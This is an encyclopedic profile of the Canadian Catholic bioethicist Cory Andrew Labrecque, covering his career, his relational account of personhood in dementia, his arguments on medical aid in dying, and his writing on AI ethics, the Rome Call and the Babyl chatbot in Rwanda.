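# Cory Andrew Labrecque's Career and Work in Catholic Bioethics

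## Education and posts at McGill, Emory and Université Laval

Cory Andrew Labrecque is a Canadian Catholic bioethicist and a professor at Université Laval, the French-language university in Quebec City. He writes and teaches on ageing, the end of life, disability, biotechnology and artificial intelligence, chiefly from Roman Catholic sources. He took a degree in anatomy and cell biology, then studied religion and later religious ethics. His later work, including on dementia and anti-ageing medicine, draws on all of that training.

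Labrecque works in theological bioethics, the study of moral questions in medicine and the life sciences from within a religious tradition. Theological bioethicists take up many of the same cases as secular ones, but they also draw on scripture, doctrine and their tradition's earlier moral reasoning. Catholic bioethicists give special weight to the Magisterium, the Church's teaching authority, which the pope and bishops exercise. Theology professors have no share in that authority. They interpret what the pope and bishops have taught, and make their own arguments on subjects the Church has not ruled on. Labrecque did this in his doctoral thesis, *In Saecula Saeculorum* (2010), on radical life extension (the lengthening of human life by decades or more). He explained that the Church had not yet ruled on the subject, so he worked from the Catechism, Vatican instructions on bioethics and encyclicals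 of John Paul II, most of which deal with other matters.

### McGill University

Labrecque earned all his degrees at McGill University in Montreal. *Cory Andrew Labrecque, PhD*, in the Journal of Humanities in Rehabilitation, lists a BSc in anatomy and cell biology, an MA in religious studies with a specialization in bioethics, and a PhD in religious ethics. His MA, from 2004, included a thesis on personhood in people with degenerative dementia. He submitted his doctoral thesis, supervised by Katherine Young, in August 2010, after about a decade in the Faculty of Religious Studies.

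Labrecque describes some of his training in the thesis acknowledgments. Gaëlle Fiasse helped him prepare for a comprehensive examination in ancient moral theory. He translated and discussed Cicero's *De Natura Deorum*, a dialogue on the nature of the gods, with Torrance Kirby. Robert Crouch, of McGill's Biomedical Ethics Unit, impressed on him the need for balanced critical analysis in ethics, and Douglas Farrow reviewed the chapter on Catholicism. Labrecque also kept up the science, giving the biology of ageing a full chapter before he turned to doctrine.

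He also taught at McGill for several years as a course lecturer. He worked for the Faculty of Religious Studies, but also for the Institute of Parasitology and the Department of Physiology, which is unusual for someone with a doctorate in religious ethics. He did at least some of this teaching before August 2010, since he thanked his students in the thesis for making teaching "the gem of my graduate career".

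### Emory University

After McGill he went to Emory University in Atlanta, where he was Raymond F. Schinazi Scholar in Bioethics and Religious Thought and directed the Master of Arts in Bioethics at the Center for Ethics. He also co-directed Catholic Studies in Emory's College of Arts and Sciences. AI and Faith's *Welcome New Founding Experts Cory Labrecque and Derek Schuurman* also lists the Faculty of Medicine among the places where he taught.

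None of Labrecque's biographical notes dates his posts at Emory, but other documents place them somewhere between 2010 and 2017. In August 2010 he wrote that he had spent his entire university career at McGill, and the library record for his 2017 article on hospitality, *Catholic Bioethics and the Incarnation of Mercy*, gives his affiliation as Université Laval.

The faculty list in Université Laval's *Formations et publications en éthique et spiritualité* includes three of Labrecque's works from the same period. In 2013, he published an article with Ruth Parker and others on what medicine and public health can learn from communication through the arts. He published two book chapters of his own in 2015. One contrasts Catholic thought with transhumanism, a philosophy and movement that advocates using technology to overcome human limits such as ageing and death. The other, on personhood at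 the margins of death, appeared in an essay collection on the ethical and practical consequences of a zombie apocalypse.

### Université Laval

Labrecque's biographical notes list different ranks at Laval because they were written at different times. The earliest dated note accompanied Université Laval's *Le concept de la personne en bioéthique théologique* (2018), a lecture of 22 March that year. He was then an associate professor (*professeur agrégé*) in the Faculty of Theology and Religious Studies and a regular member of IDÉA, the university's institute of applied ethics. He already held a teaching chair, the chair of educational leadership in the ethics of life (*Chaire de leadership en enseignement en éthique de la vie*), and was its first holder.

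Labrecque was still an associate professor around September 2020, when AI and Faith announced his arrival, but by then he was also vice-dean of the faculty and director of its graduate programmes in theology. The author's note to his October 2020 paper, *Vulnerability, Dependency, and Trust in the Shadow of Medical Aid in Dying*, gives the same titles. He became a full professor within the next three years. In *Labrecque for Montreal, “And Death Shall Have No Dominion”*, the announcement of a lecture on 20 October 2023, McEwan (2023) introduced him as professor, chair holder, vice-dean and director of graduate programmes. Three weeks later, Université Laval's *« Il le vit et fut saisi de compassion »* (2023) called him *professeur titulaire*, the unambiguous French title for a full professor, and vice-dean of studies. Any note that calls him an associate professor therefore probably dates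 from 2023 or earlier.

### Teaching and writing in two languages

McGill and Emory teach in English and Laval in French, and Labrecque has lectured to the public in both languages. In March 2018 he gave a lunchtime talk in French on the Laval campus. He began by observing that current disputes in bioethics over abortion, assisted reproduction and advance medical directives all depend on the concept of the person, which the disputants rarely define. He then examined two basic approaches to defining it, paying particular attention to what theological ethics can offer.

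On 20 October 2023, Labrecque spoke online in English to the Montreal chapter of the Canadian Scientific and Christian Affiliation about transhumanism and Christianity "in pursuit of immortality", a subject he had worked on since his doctorate. On 9 November he spoke in French about how to accompany someone who asks for medical aid in dying, the Canadian legal term for a death that a clinician brings about or assists at the patient's request. He asked what companions should do when the convictions of the patient, the family and the care team conflict, and whether the duty to accompany has limits. He explored Catholic answers, though he held that such tensions arise in any community. Twenty people could attend in person, and others could join online.

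Université Laval lists eighteen of his publications up to 2023, twelve in English and six in French. The list is incomplete, as it omits his 2017 article on mercy. The earliest French item is an article on dying with dignity, published in *Prêtre et Pasteur* in December 2017, so he seems to have begun publishing in French at about the time he came to Laval. He wrote all six French pieces alone. The five co-authored English works include two statements on health care in the *National Catholic Bioethics Quarterly* and a set of ethical principles for human cellular biotechnologies in *Nature Biotechnology*.

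Labrecque wrote much of his French work for readers outside academic ethics. *Spiritualitésanté*, an online magazine of Quebec City's university hospital, published his articles on art, religion and healing in 2018 and on keeping watch with the sick in 2020. *Argument*, a review of politics, society and history, published his essay on fragility during the pandemic in January 2021. His English work was more often for scholars, but Cardus, a Canadian Christian think tank, published his 2020 paper on medical aid in dying.

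Less public information is available about his regular courses at Laval. The faculty lists its professors' publications alongside its programmes in theological ethics and, at graduate level, in applied ethics and health, which are the areas of his chair and professorship.

### The Pontifical Academy for Life

Labrecque's best-known position outside the university is corresponding member of the Pontifical Academy for Life, which John Paul II founded in February 1994 to uphold the worth of human life and each person's dignity. The Vatican's current statutes for the academy, *Statuto della Pontificia Accademia per la Vita* (2026), give it three tasks: to study problems about human life across the disciplines, to educate people in what the Church calls a culture of life, and to inform Church leaders, medical institutions, the media and the public of its results. Its members meet in a general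 assembly every year, join working groups, follow legislation in different countries, and publish. The academy's president, Renzo Pegoraro, named palliative care, data and fairness in health systems among its concerns in a July 2025 Catholic News Service interview, *CNS interviews the new president of the Pontifical Academy for Life*.

The academy is an advisory body, and its work is mostly scientific. It can contribute to papal teaching, as Pegoraro hoped it would on artificial intelligence, but it does not exercise the Magisterium. Its statutes provide for an ecclesiastical counsellor to check that its pronouncements agree with Catholic doctrine. The post stays vacant whenever the president or the chancellor is a cleric. A member's own books and lectures have no official standing.

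Ordinary and corresponding members differ mainly in who appoints them and for how long:

| | Ordinary member | Corresponding member |
|---|---|---|
| Who appoints | The pope, after hearing the governing council | The governing council |
| Term | Five years | Five years |
| Renewal | Repeatedly, up to the age of 80 | At most twice, so fifteen years in all |
| Limit on numbers | Seventy | None in the statutes |

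Four of the six counsellors on the governing council must also be ordinary members. Under the statutes, members of every grade must attend the assembly, where they may vote and propose topics for study. Corresponding members contribute expertise from their own country and academic field, according to Fides' *Bishop Raimo appointed to the Pontifical Academy for Life*, a Finnish Catholic notice of one such appointment.

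The academy chooses members of every grade without regard to religion, but they all undertake to promote and defend principles on the value of life and human dignity as the Magisterium understands them. A member who publicly and deliberately contradicts those principles can lose the title. That gives some reason for caution when a member's conclusions match Church teaching. Labrecque's view of personhood, though, was already in place in his 2004 thesis, and the first sign of his membership comes sixteen years later.

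That sign is the AI and Faith announcement of 2020. The date of his appointment is uncertain, but it was probably after Pope Francis's 2016 reform of the Pontifical Academy for Life. The reform ended the terms of most of the academy's 139 academicians, according to Catholic News Agency's *What is the Vatican's Pontifical Academy for Life*. The rules for corresponding members are the same today as in Pope Francis's *Statutes of the Pontifical Academy for Life* (2016). The 2026 change reported in the National Catholic Register's *Pope Leo XIV Promulgates New Statutes for Pontifical Academy for Life* was a new category of "supporters", people without an academic profile who back the academy's aims.

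Labrecque is still a member in 2026 only if his membership was renewed, because any five-year term running in September 2020 ended by September 2025. Université Laval described him as a member in November 2023, the last dated mention, and so does a later, undated profile, AI and Faith's *Cory Andrew Labrecque, PhD*. If he first joined after the 2016 statutes took effect in January 2017, the three-term limit would not exclude him before 2032, so the council could have reappointed him.

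### Other offices

Labrecque's most prominent office in Canada is in a secular body, the Canadian Bioethics Society. He was its president-elect in October and November 2023 and had become president by the time of the later AI and Faith profile. He was vice-president of Quebec's National Committee for Ethics and Ageing (*Comité national d'éthique sur le vieillissement*) by 2020 and still held that office in November 2023.

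McEwan wrote in October 2023 that the Canadian Conference of Catholic Bishops had "recently appointed" Labrecque to the Faith and Life Sciences Reference Group of the Canadian Council of Churches, which brings together several Christian denominations.

Labrecque has also taken on two roles related to artificial intelligence. In September 2020 he joined AI and Faith, an organization of specialists in religion, ethics and computing, as one of its founding experts. Shortly before, he had written for its newsletter about the Rome Call for AI Ethics, a Vatican-backed declaration of principles. The organization now lists him as an adviser. He also belongs to a Vatican-sponsored research group on AI. This membership appears in the later AI and Faith profile but not in the notes of 2020 or 2023.

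## Personhood, vulnerability and the end of life

Labrecque planned to become a doctor until his grandmother developed dementia. He began missing classes and exams to be with her, and friends warned him that he was risking his career for someone who was "not really your grandmother anymore", as Stockland reported in *MAiD to be Vulnerable* in autumn 2020. Labrecque wondered what that could mean. He found people asking the question seriously in courses on religion and ethics, and he tries to answer it in most of his work on medical ethics.

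### The functional account of personhood

On a functional account of personhood, being a person, or having a person's worth, depends on capacities such as reasoning or memory. *Transcending the Functional Self*, Labrecque's (2004) MA thesis on dementia, examined several such accounts. Joseph Fletcher, an Episcopal priest and ethicist, listed fifteen marks of a human person, including self-awareness, a sense of time, concern for others and a working neocortex. He doubted that anyone with an IQ below 40 was a person, and excluded anyone below 20. James Walters made personhood a matter of degree, with a being's claim to life growing stronger the closer it comes to the self-conscious life of a normal adult. Michael Tooley tied the right to life to having a concept of oneself as a continuing subject. Peter Singer holds that rationality, autonomy and self-consciousness affect how wrong it is to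 kill a being, but that membership of the human species does not. He still gives the suffering of nonpersons the same weight as similar suffering in persons.

Labrecque's objections vary in strength. He points out that people lose consciousness in sleep and under anaesthetic without ceasing to be persons. This is a difficulty for Fletcher, but Labrecque also reports Tooley's reply that a temporary loss leaves the right to life intact if the capacities will return. That reply does not cover advanced dementia, in which they will not return. Labrecque also complains that functional theorists seldom specify which capacities are necessary and which are sufficient. This is fair, though the capacities can still be relevant without a clear boundary. He notes too that Singer spent tens of thousands of dollars on care for his own mother, who had Alzheimer's disease, and admitted that the issue was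 harder than he had thought. This suggests that Singer's theory is hard to live by, which is a weaker objection than that it is false.

Labrecque is more persuasive when he argues that observers know little about what a patient has lost, because they infer it from what she can no longer express. He cites the psychologist Steven Sabat on implicit memory, in which experience changes a person's behaviour even though she cannot say what she has learned. People with dementia can also keep their sense of shame, their pride and their concern for others. Wrong inferences harm patients. Those with Alzheimer's reportedly receive few painkillers, partly because they cannot describe their pain. However, a functional theorist could accept all of this and count more patients as persons, so Labrecque needs a different basis for personhood if he is to reject the functional account.

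### The case of Ms. W.

Labrecque imagines a patient, Ms. W., who is eighty-seven and received her diagnosis more than ten years ago. She is bedridden and incontinent, can still say three or four words, and apparently recognizes no one. Yet when someone visits, she is alert, makes eye contact and exchanges sounds with them.

Ms. W. is no longer a person by Fletcher's criteria, and her claim to life has weakened by Walters's. Singer would still take her pain into account. Allen Buchanan and Helga Kuhse go further and deny that she is the same individual as before. In their view, dementia has destroyed the "then" self, and the current patient has no connection with it.

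Labrecque instead starts with the woman's body and relationships. He argues that identity is tied to the body and that social life shapes the body, so family and carers can help preserve her personhood through it. On his account, her decades before the illness and her present belong to the same biography, so the visitor is meeting the same woman, late in her life. He compares a life to a play in which one actor takes many parts.

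The difference matters most when a patient has left instructions. Suppose Ms. W. had signed a directive refusing treatment in such a state, but now seems content. Labrecque finds it curious that some scholars insist on obeying the directive while denying any link between its author and the patient. Ronald Dworkin and Stephen Post, who do accept a link, also give the earlier self considerable authority. Labrecque is closer to Rebecca Dresser, who puts the patient's present welfare first. He argues that continuity is different from permanence, because people drop old interests and form new ones throughout their lives, and patients with dementia may do so too. He would not enforce earlier wishes that clearly no longer concern the patient.

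Labrecque's idea of biography has to answer two separate questions: whether Ms. W. is a person, and whether she is the same person as before. *As Long As I'm Me*, an article on decision-making in dementia, argues that when someone with dementia disposes of property, identity with the earlier self matters rather than moral personhood. A critic could therefore grant Ms. W. full moral worth and still doubt that she is the woman who signed the directive.

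If relationships sustain personhood, a patient whom nobody visits might lose it through neglect. Labrecque avoids this result by drawing on the Jewish and Christian belief, which has parallels in Sufi Islam, that God made human beings in his image. On this view, their worth does not depend on their capacities or on society's recognition. Without that belief or a secular substitute, his relational account protects only people who have relationships.

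### Disability in the healing stories of Jesus

That belief also underlies the argument of *Personhood, Embodiment, and Disability Bioethics in the Healing Narratives of Jesus* (Labrecque, 2015), an article for rehabilitation professionals. The article probably appeared on 17 October 2017, the date in its web address. The journal and Labrecque himself date it to 23 February 2015, but it refers to a web page that he consulted on 18 October 2016. It also gives his post at Laval, and the author's note to Labrecque and Grushcow's *Who is my Neighbour?* dates his return to Quebec to 2016.

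Labrecque begins with the biblical scholar John Pilch, who held that people in the first-century Mediterranean thought of health more as a state of being than as an ability to do things. Disability was a state that others looked down on. So the Gospel writers seldom name the people Jesus heals, and introduce them by their bodily conditions: the man with the withered hand, the bent-over woman, the bleeding woman, the leper, the paralysed man.

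Labrecque then discusses the man at the pool of Beth-zatha, in John 5, who has been ill for thirty-eight years. Jesus asks the man whether he wants to be made well, and Labrecque finds it significant that Jesus does not assume the answer. The man replies that he has no one to put him into the water. His condition has disabled him, but so have the people around him, who treat dependency as his failure when it is part of everyone's life.

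Labrecque draws on Paul's first letter to the Corinthians, which describes the Church as one body whose weaker members are indispensable. He also discusses three Gospel stories in which nobody is ill: those of Zacchaeus the tax collector, the woman caught in adultery, and Peter after he has denied Jesus. In each, Jesus restores someone's place among other people. Labrecque concludes that healing in the Gospels has more to do with meaning and relationship than with cure, and he reads Jesus's touch as a gesture of solidarity with outcasts.

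Jesus usually does cure the sick, which poses a difficulty for Labrecque's reading. If the leper can rejoin the community only once his skin is clear, the story seems to confirm that he had to meet the community's standard. Labrecque concedes that most of the healings make bodies conform to that standard again, but he replies that Jesus reaffirms a personhood that the sick never lost. He bases this on Genesis, where God creates all human beings in his image. Since this crucial premise comes from Genesis and not from the healing stories, the stories illustrate his view of personhood more than they prove it.

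Labrecque gets more direct support from the story of the man born blind in John 9. Observers argue over whose sin caused the man's blindness and question him. When they dislike his answers, they go to his parents instead, which Labrecque calls an affront to the man's autonomy. The sighted observers learn nothing, and the reader sees that they are the ones who are really impaired. Labrecque ends with the crucifixion, in which Jesus becomes a disabled and dependent body.

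Labrecque describes the task of rehabilitation professionals as fostering dialogue among patients, families and caregivers. He presents the stories as a resource for Christians among them who are looking for meaning in a life-changing illness or disability. He asks little else of the professionals in practical terms and offers no clinical method.

### Medical aid in dying

According to ARPA Canada, a Christian group opposed to medical aid in dying, Canada's Parliament legalized the practice in 2016 for people whose natural death was reasonably foreseeable and extended it in 2021 to people who are not dying. In 2024 Parliament delayed access until March 2027 for people whose only condition is a mental illness. In *Two Views of Vulnerability* (2023), Lazin and Chandler describe a pattern in which courts strike down limits on eligibility and Parliament then widens eligibility.

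Labrecque wrote his Cardus paper in 2020, while the second of these laws was still a bill. His argument has four steps:

1. Everyone who has a body is vulnerable. The word comes from the Latin for "wound", and he follows the legal theorist Martha Fineman in holding that vulnerability and dependency are universal, although society idealizes independence.
2. Because people share this condition, they owe one another solidarity, by which he means a lasting commitment to the good of each person.
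3. Patients expose their bodies, weaknesses and dying to a near-stranger, so medicine depends on trust, which doctors now have to earn.
4. If doctors may end the lives of people who are not dying, they will have to work harder to earn it.

Labrecque concludes that doctor and patient are bound by a covenant, a mutual commitment deeper than a contract. He borrows the phrase "a covenant of presence to the other" from an Anglican task force and understands it as a promise to remain at someone's side. He asks for clearer definitions of autonomy, suffering and dignity, and for health professionals to have the training and time to talk with patients about their suffering. He does not end by demanding a ban on euthanasia, and his argument does not use the Catholic Church's condemnation of it.

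He also asks for consistency. He wonders why, if respect for autonomy justifies the practice, the bill excluded people whose only condition was a mental illness, or why the law should refuse someone who is merely tired of life. Defenders can reply that autonomy is compatible with limits that protect the quality of a decision. The health minister, whom he quotes, said the decision must be free of outside pressure and of "a temporary period of despair".

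His figures come from Health Canada's report on 2019, in which 82.1 percent of patients listed losing the ability to engage in meaningful activities among the kinds of suffering behind their requests, and 78.1 percent listed losing the ability to perform daily ones. Labrecque links this to feeling tired of life. But many patients evidently gave more than one reason, and only people whose deaths were foreseeable were eligible in 2019, so the figures are little guide to the people whom the bill would add. He also notes that 263 patients withdrew their requests that year, but doesn't give the total number of requests. The withdrawals still show that some people change their minds, which is a good reason to worry about the bill's provision for acting on earlier consent once a patient has lost capacity. Ms. W.'s directive raises the same problem. Labrecque cites no measurements from before or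 after legalization to support his central claim, which is about trust.

The best autonomy-based defence of assisted dying accepts his first step. *Assisted dying, vulnerability, and the potential value of prospective legal authorization* (2025), in the Medical Law Review, applies vulnerability theory to the ban in England and Wales, and calls it a blunt tool that lacks compassion and neglects personal autonomy. The argument might continue as follows. People in intolerable pain are vulnerable to that pain, and a ban takes away their control over it. A competent adult is the best judge of whether her life is bearable. Illness and dependence do not remove her ability to decide, and assuming they do is the stigma Fineman deplores. The state should therefore check whether each person who asks is competent and free from pressure, instead of refusing every request.

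Both sides agree that people are vulnerable, but they disagree about what follows from this. Labrecque sees the wish to control death as a symptom of a culture that despises dependency. His opponents see it as a reasonable preference, and they think a doctor who grants it may be remaining faithful to the patient.

They also disagree about facts, chiefly whether assisted dying puts pressure on disabled, old and poor people. Raikin (2025), in *In Contrast to Carter*, another Cardus publication, finds that disabled Canadians die this way disproportionately often. Some disproportion is inevitable because only people with a serious illness, disease or disability qualify, so the finding does not establish pressure. By contrast, a physician whose testimony to Parliament appears on openparliament.ca said that the more vulnerable patients tended to want aggressive treatment and became suspicious when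 doctors raised the possibility of doing less. That is one clinician's experience, but it suggests that distrust among these patients has older causes than assisted dying. Neither source shows whether legalization has reduced trust.

### Presence and hospitality

Labrecque developed the idea of presence for French readers. His essay "Restez ici et veillez avec moi" ("Stay here and watch with me"), published in December 2020, treats accompanying the sick as a sacred ministry that often falls on people without warning, training or respite. In "Corps blessé, corps ressuscité" ("Wounded body, risen body"), written for a 2023 volume, he argues that every body can be wounded and that wounded bodies have the same dignity as all others.

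Labrecque argues that even if everyone is vulnerable, the word can still help identify who needs protection, because poverty, injustice and lack of access to resources make some people more vulnerable than others. He cites as an example the nutrition experiments that Canadian officials conducted on hundreds of Indigenous people in the 1940s and 1950s. He acknowledges that labelling a group as vulnerable can stigmatize it, but says it can also show where protection is missing.

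Labrecque (2024), in *Hospes venit, Christus venit*, found a historical model in Santa Maria della Scala, a hospital that operated in Siena from about 1090 to 1990. The title is a Benedictine maxim meaning "a guest comes, Christ comes". The hospital took in pilgrims, the poor, the sick and abandoned children, of whom it had more than 300 in 1298. In a fresco of 1440–41 by Domenico di Bartolo, an attendant washes a young man with a bleeding thigh before the surgeon starts work, and Labrecque sees in this an echo of Jesus washing his disciples' feet. Healing there included food, shelter, schooling and dowries. Charity became more selective in the late Middle Ages as suspicion of the "undeserving" poor grew, and Labrecque acknowledges that this affected Siena too.

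### Religious arguments in public bioethics

Labrecque's case for the unconditional worth of patients like Ms. W. depends on a belief about God that many of his colleagues reject. He addressed this problem in an October 2022 conference paper, which forms his half of *Who is my Neighbour?* (2023), co-authored with Grushcow. He writes that he is often the only theologian on an ethics committee and chooses his words carefully because the other members might discount his reasoning from the start.

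Labrecque quotes the theologian Stanley Hauerwas on a dilemma facing theology. If it only confirms what people can know on other grounds, there seems to be no reason to bother with it, but if it adds something that depends on faith, it seems unable to persuade anyone without faith.

Labrecque answers first that translating theological terms into secular ones loses content. "Contract" leaves out much of what "covenant" means, and respect for autonomy is a thinner idea than love of neighbour. He also argues that theology can contribute even when others don't accept its premises. He cites James Gustafson's remark that theology "can force questions you ought to be aware of", and Lisa Sowle Cahill's advice to remain openly theological while seeking common cause with others. He also points to the Muslim scholar Ingrid Mattson, who argued from Islamic sources that people owe it to one another to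 be in relationship, a view similar to one he had reached from Christian sources.

The example of Mattson shows that believers of different faiths can reach the same conclusion, but it gives an unbeliever no reason to join them. Fineman argues without any theology that vulnerability is universal, which is the part of Labrecque's argument most likely to persuade her. Gustafson's point is stronger. A committee member who rejects the image of God can still take seriously a question that it prompts, such as whether the committee has mistaken a patient's silence for absence. The committee must still find an answer that its members can share.

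McCarthy, Homan and Rozier argue in *There's No Harm in Talking* that theologians are partly responsible for the separation of religious and secular bioethics, because theologians have paid less attention to conveying their ideas in a pluralistic debate. Labrecque puts more weight on the secularization of the field. Still, his paper on medical aid in dying comes close to what McCarthy and colleagues recommend. It draws on Fineman and Health Canada as well as John Paul II, and readers can accept Labrecque's requests for time, training and clear terms without sharing his faith.

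## Technology and artificial intelligence

Two of Labrecque's articles on artificial intelligence start from the general assembly of the Pontifical Academy for Life, which he attended as a corresponding member in Vatican City in late February 2020. The assembly's theme was "The 'Good' Algorithm? Artificial Intelligence, Ethics, Law, and Health". *The Rome Call for AI Ethics*, an August 2020 essay for AI and Faith, describes the closing ceremony. "To Tend or to Subdue?", a 2022 article in the journal *Religions*, covers the meeting as a whole. Trothen and Mercer (2022) reprinted the article in *Ethics, Religion, and Spiritual Health*.

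### The assembly of 2020 and the Babyl example

Participants spent much of the three days on medicine. Some feared that firms would offer to buy patients' medical data from poorer countries, or that algorithms would repeat the prejudices of the people who programmed them. Some thought doctors and patients would become more distant from each other once both had the same diagnostic tools. Others hoped that software would record patients' histories and symptoms so that doctors could sit with them instead of typing. Labrecque found this last prediction interesting, and it suits his emphasis on presence at the bedside. He does not consider that a hospital might use the time saved to book more patients.

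His main example comes from a 2018 film that Jen Copestake, a BBC technology reporter, showed the assembly. Part of the film was about Babyl, a digital health service in Rwanda owned by the British company Babylon. Patients described their symptoms to a chatbot, which gave advice or arranged an appointment with a remote doctor. Some users in the film were delighted to get care they had only dreamed of. Others complained that the service widened the gap between rich and poor, partly because patients needed a phone to use it.

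Rwanda's health minister at the time, Diane Gashumba, pointed to a different fault. Babyl's designers had worked from a British perspective and had too little Rwandan data, so the service largely overlooked malaria when it assessed symptoms. Malaria is a major public health problem in Rwanda but rarely the cause of a fever in Britain.

Labrecque concludes that designers are limited by their own experience and that AI needs more cooperation across countries and cultures. He quotes the theologian Jordan Wales, who observed that makers reshape matter to fit human imagination and purpose. Wales made the remark in *Artificial Intelligence and Moral Theology* (2022), a published conversation among eleven scholars, including Labrecque. The malaria example supports Labrecque's conclusion well, although he does not say whether Babylon later corrected the fault.

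Babyl closed in September 2023, a month after Babylon collapsed. It had 2.8 million users at the end of 2022, about a fifth of Rwanda's population, according to Telecare Aware's *Babylon Health files for US Chapter 7 bankruptcy, winding down Babyl Rwanda*. Humuza's *Digital Primary Health in Rwanda* (2026) describes the system as under redesign.

That study drew on the views of 192 patients, health workers and Babyl agents, gathered while the service was still running. It attributes the service's end to several problems, including dependence on donors and poor integration with local health centres, whose staff could not see Babyl's consultation records. It also found that every participant over fifty needed an agent's help, yet about four in ten of the health centres had no agent. Better-educated urban people with smartphones used the service most. Good evidence therefore supports the complaint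 about rich and poor, which Labrecque mentions only briefly.

### The Rome Call for AI Ethics

The assembly ended with a ceremony on 28 February 2020, where the academy's president, Vincenzo Paglia, read Pope Francis's address because Francis was ill. Francis warned that a few people can know everything about everyone else, while the rest know nothing about them. He proposed "algor-ethics", the ethical development of algorithms, as a way to bring the principles of Catholic social teaching into digital technology.

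Five people then became the first signatories of the Rome Call for AI Ethics: Paglia, Microsoft's president Brad Smith, IBM's executive vice-president John Kelly III, Qu Dongyu of the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, and Italy's innovation minister, Paola Pisano. They committed themselves to six principles:

1. Transparency: AI systems must in principle be explainable.
2. Inclusion: AI must take account of everyone's needs, so that all can benefit.
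3. Responsibility: those who design and deploy AI must act responsibly and openly.
4. Impartiality: they must not create or act according to bias.
5. Reliability: AI systems must work reliably.
6. Security and privacy: AI systems must be secure and respect users' privacy.

Labrecque says that Church leaders led the project and submitted the text to the Holy See's secretary of state for approval, but that it is not an official publication of the academy. He credits it to leading experts on AI, some of them academy members. The distinction is subtle, because the academy's president signed the text and Labrecque's own bibliography lists the academy as its first author.

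Labrecque reused most of the 2020 essay in the 2022 article but toned down some of the praise. He called the list of speakers "peculiar" instead of "unprecedented", and the Rome Call "a declaration of sorts" instead of "ground-breaking".

Under the principles, Babylon would have had to test the software on Rwandan patients (reliability), find a way to reach people without phones (inclusion), and make it possible for a doctor to find out why the software ranked one illness above another (transparency). But the wording is loose enough that a firm could sell a system that nobody can yet explain and maintain that it is explainable "in principle". The principles also do not set a standard for how often a reliable system may miss malaria.

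Labrecque names no body that would enforce the principles. The signatories expressed a "desire to work together", a promise that carries no penalties. He acknowledges that someone still has to spell out the principles and determine how they could influence policy and industry, especially where they seem to obstruct innovation and productivity. He comes closest to an institutional answer when he quotes Francis, who thought it was not enough to trust developers' moral sense and wanted "intermediate social bodies" to express the ethical concerns of users and educators. Labrecque does not say who would set up these bodies or what powers they would have. In practice, enforcement would have to come from governments or from the companies themselves.

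None of the six principles mentions the environment, so a company could satisfy all of them while running its data centres on coal. But elsewhere in the Rome Call, the signatories count technology as true progress only if it cares for the planet, and Labrecque based his 2022 article on that requirement.

### The argument of "To Tend or to Subdue?"

The title refers to God's commands to human beings in Genesis to till and keep the garden (chapter 2) and to subdue the earth and have dominion over its creatures (chapter 1). Labrecque asks how Catholics should understand technology in light of both.

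Labrecque starts with the more favourable reading of technology. Benedict XVI wrote in 2009 that technology is a response to God's command to till and keep the land. On this view, people who invent tools are doing what God asked of them, as long as the tools serve human beings and strengthen their bond with the environment. Labrecque also cites the Church's 2004 compendium of social teaching, which describes human inventions as a sign of God's grace and technology as a source of help against hunger and disease.

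The command to subdue the earth allows people to alter nature to some degree, but the compendium rules out absolute or despotic power over it. People who take dominion to mean mastery treat nature as a machine, divide it into parts and value it only for its uses. The Church considers this attitude the root of the ecological crisis. The attitude also endangers people. Labrecque opens the article with a 1986 Vatican instruction, which warned that whoever possesses technology has power over the earth and over other people.

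Francis developed this criticism in his 2015 encyclical *Laudato Si'*. The technocratic paradigm is his term for treating everything as material to be controlled by technique. As Labrecque explains it, people who think this way put control above relationships and responsibility, and they forget the value of limits. They also split the ecological crisis into separate technical problems and miss the connections between them. Francis did not reject technical solutions, but he thought they would treat only symptoms unless people also changed how they live.

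Labrecque himself applies this to AI. He writes that AI can help save energy, monitor endangered species and pollution, and track sea ice and coral bleaching, but that its hardware and data centres can also have a large carbon footprint and produce a great deal of electronic waste. He covers AI's own energy use only briefly, gives no figures, and does not say how to decide whether a particular system does more good than harm.

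As an alternative, Labrecque proposes ecological solidarity, a duty of care that covers human beings and the natural systems they depend on. The phrase comes from environmental ethics, and he connects it with calls by John Paul II and Benedict XVI for a wider solidarity. He concludes that the Church will judge progress in AI by whether this solidarity has grown, not by how much more control people have gained. He presents this as the Church's measure but cites no Church document that applies it to AI, so it is better read as his own inference from papal teaching.

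By this measure, a new model that makes its owners more powerful and uses more electricity, while doing little for anyone else, is clearly not progress. The measure is harder to apply when the two parts of solidarity conflict, as when a digital health service brings doctors to remote villages but depends on a polluting data centre. Labrecque follows the Catechism in placing human beings at the summit of creation, and notes that the Church refuses to give all living things equal dignity. He also maintains that other creatures have a dignity of their own because God created them. These views suggest that the villagers' needs come first, but they don't establish how much damage those needs would justify.

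### Limits and rest

The article ends with a discussion of the Sabbath, the part that draws least on *Laudato Si'*. Labrecque observes that people usually discuss innovation as a matter of overcoming limits. In Genesis, though, God rests immediately after creating human beings, and later books of the Bible command people to stop work and let the land rest. Labrecque takes this to mean that limits are part of the human task and not an obstacle to it. He quotes Rabbi Norman Lamm, who sees giving up work on the seventh day as an admission that the earth belongs to God.

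This idea is more distinctive than stewardship, which almost everyone in the debate can endorse, but it is harder to apply. Labrecque admits that he "cannot be sure how tech giants will translate" the call to limitation and rest. He wants people to pause and think about risk, inequality, discrimination and the dignity of work, but he does not propose a moratorium or a cap on computing. He also offers no general test for which limits to respect, though he plainly thinks some, such as vulnerability to malaria, should be overcome.

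Labrecque (2024) returned to the subject of limits in *Considérations éthiques sur la technologie et l'intelligence artificielle au service d'êtres limités* ("Ethical considerations on technology and artificial intelligence in the service of limited beings"), an article in the French-language journal *Lumen Vitae*. The full text is behind a paywall, but in the abstract he writes that AI is developing so fast that policymakers, ethicists and theologians struggle to keep up, and offers a "preliminary conversation" about technology from a Roman Catholic perspective. He identifies three concerns that AI raises: relationality, embodiment, and limitation or loss.

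All three are familiar from his work on dementia and medical aid in dying. The word for embodiment in the French abstract is *incarnation*, which is also the word for the Christian doctrine that God became human. The 2024 title also suggests a change of emphasis, since its "limited beings" are evidently people, whereas in 2022 Labrecque was mainly concerned with limits on what people may do to the earth.

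### The Vatican's AI Research Group

Labrecque belongs to the AI Research Group of the Centre for Digital Culture, part of the Vatican's Dicastery for Culture and Education. The group's members are North American theologians, philosophers and ethicists. They planned to meet for the first time in March 2020, but the pandemic forced them online. Three working groups met monthly until the members could gather at Santa Clara University in September 2022.

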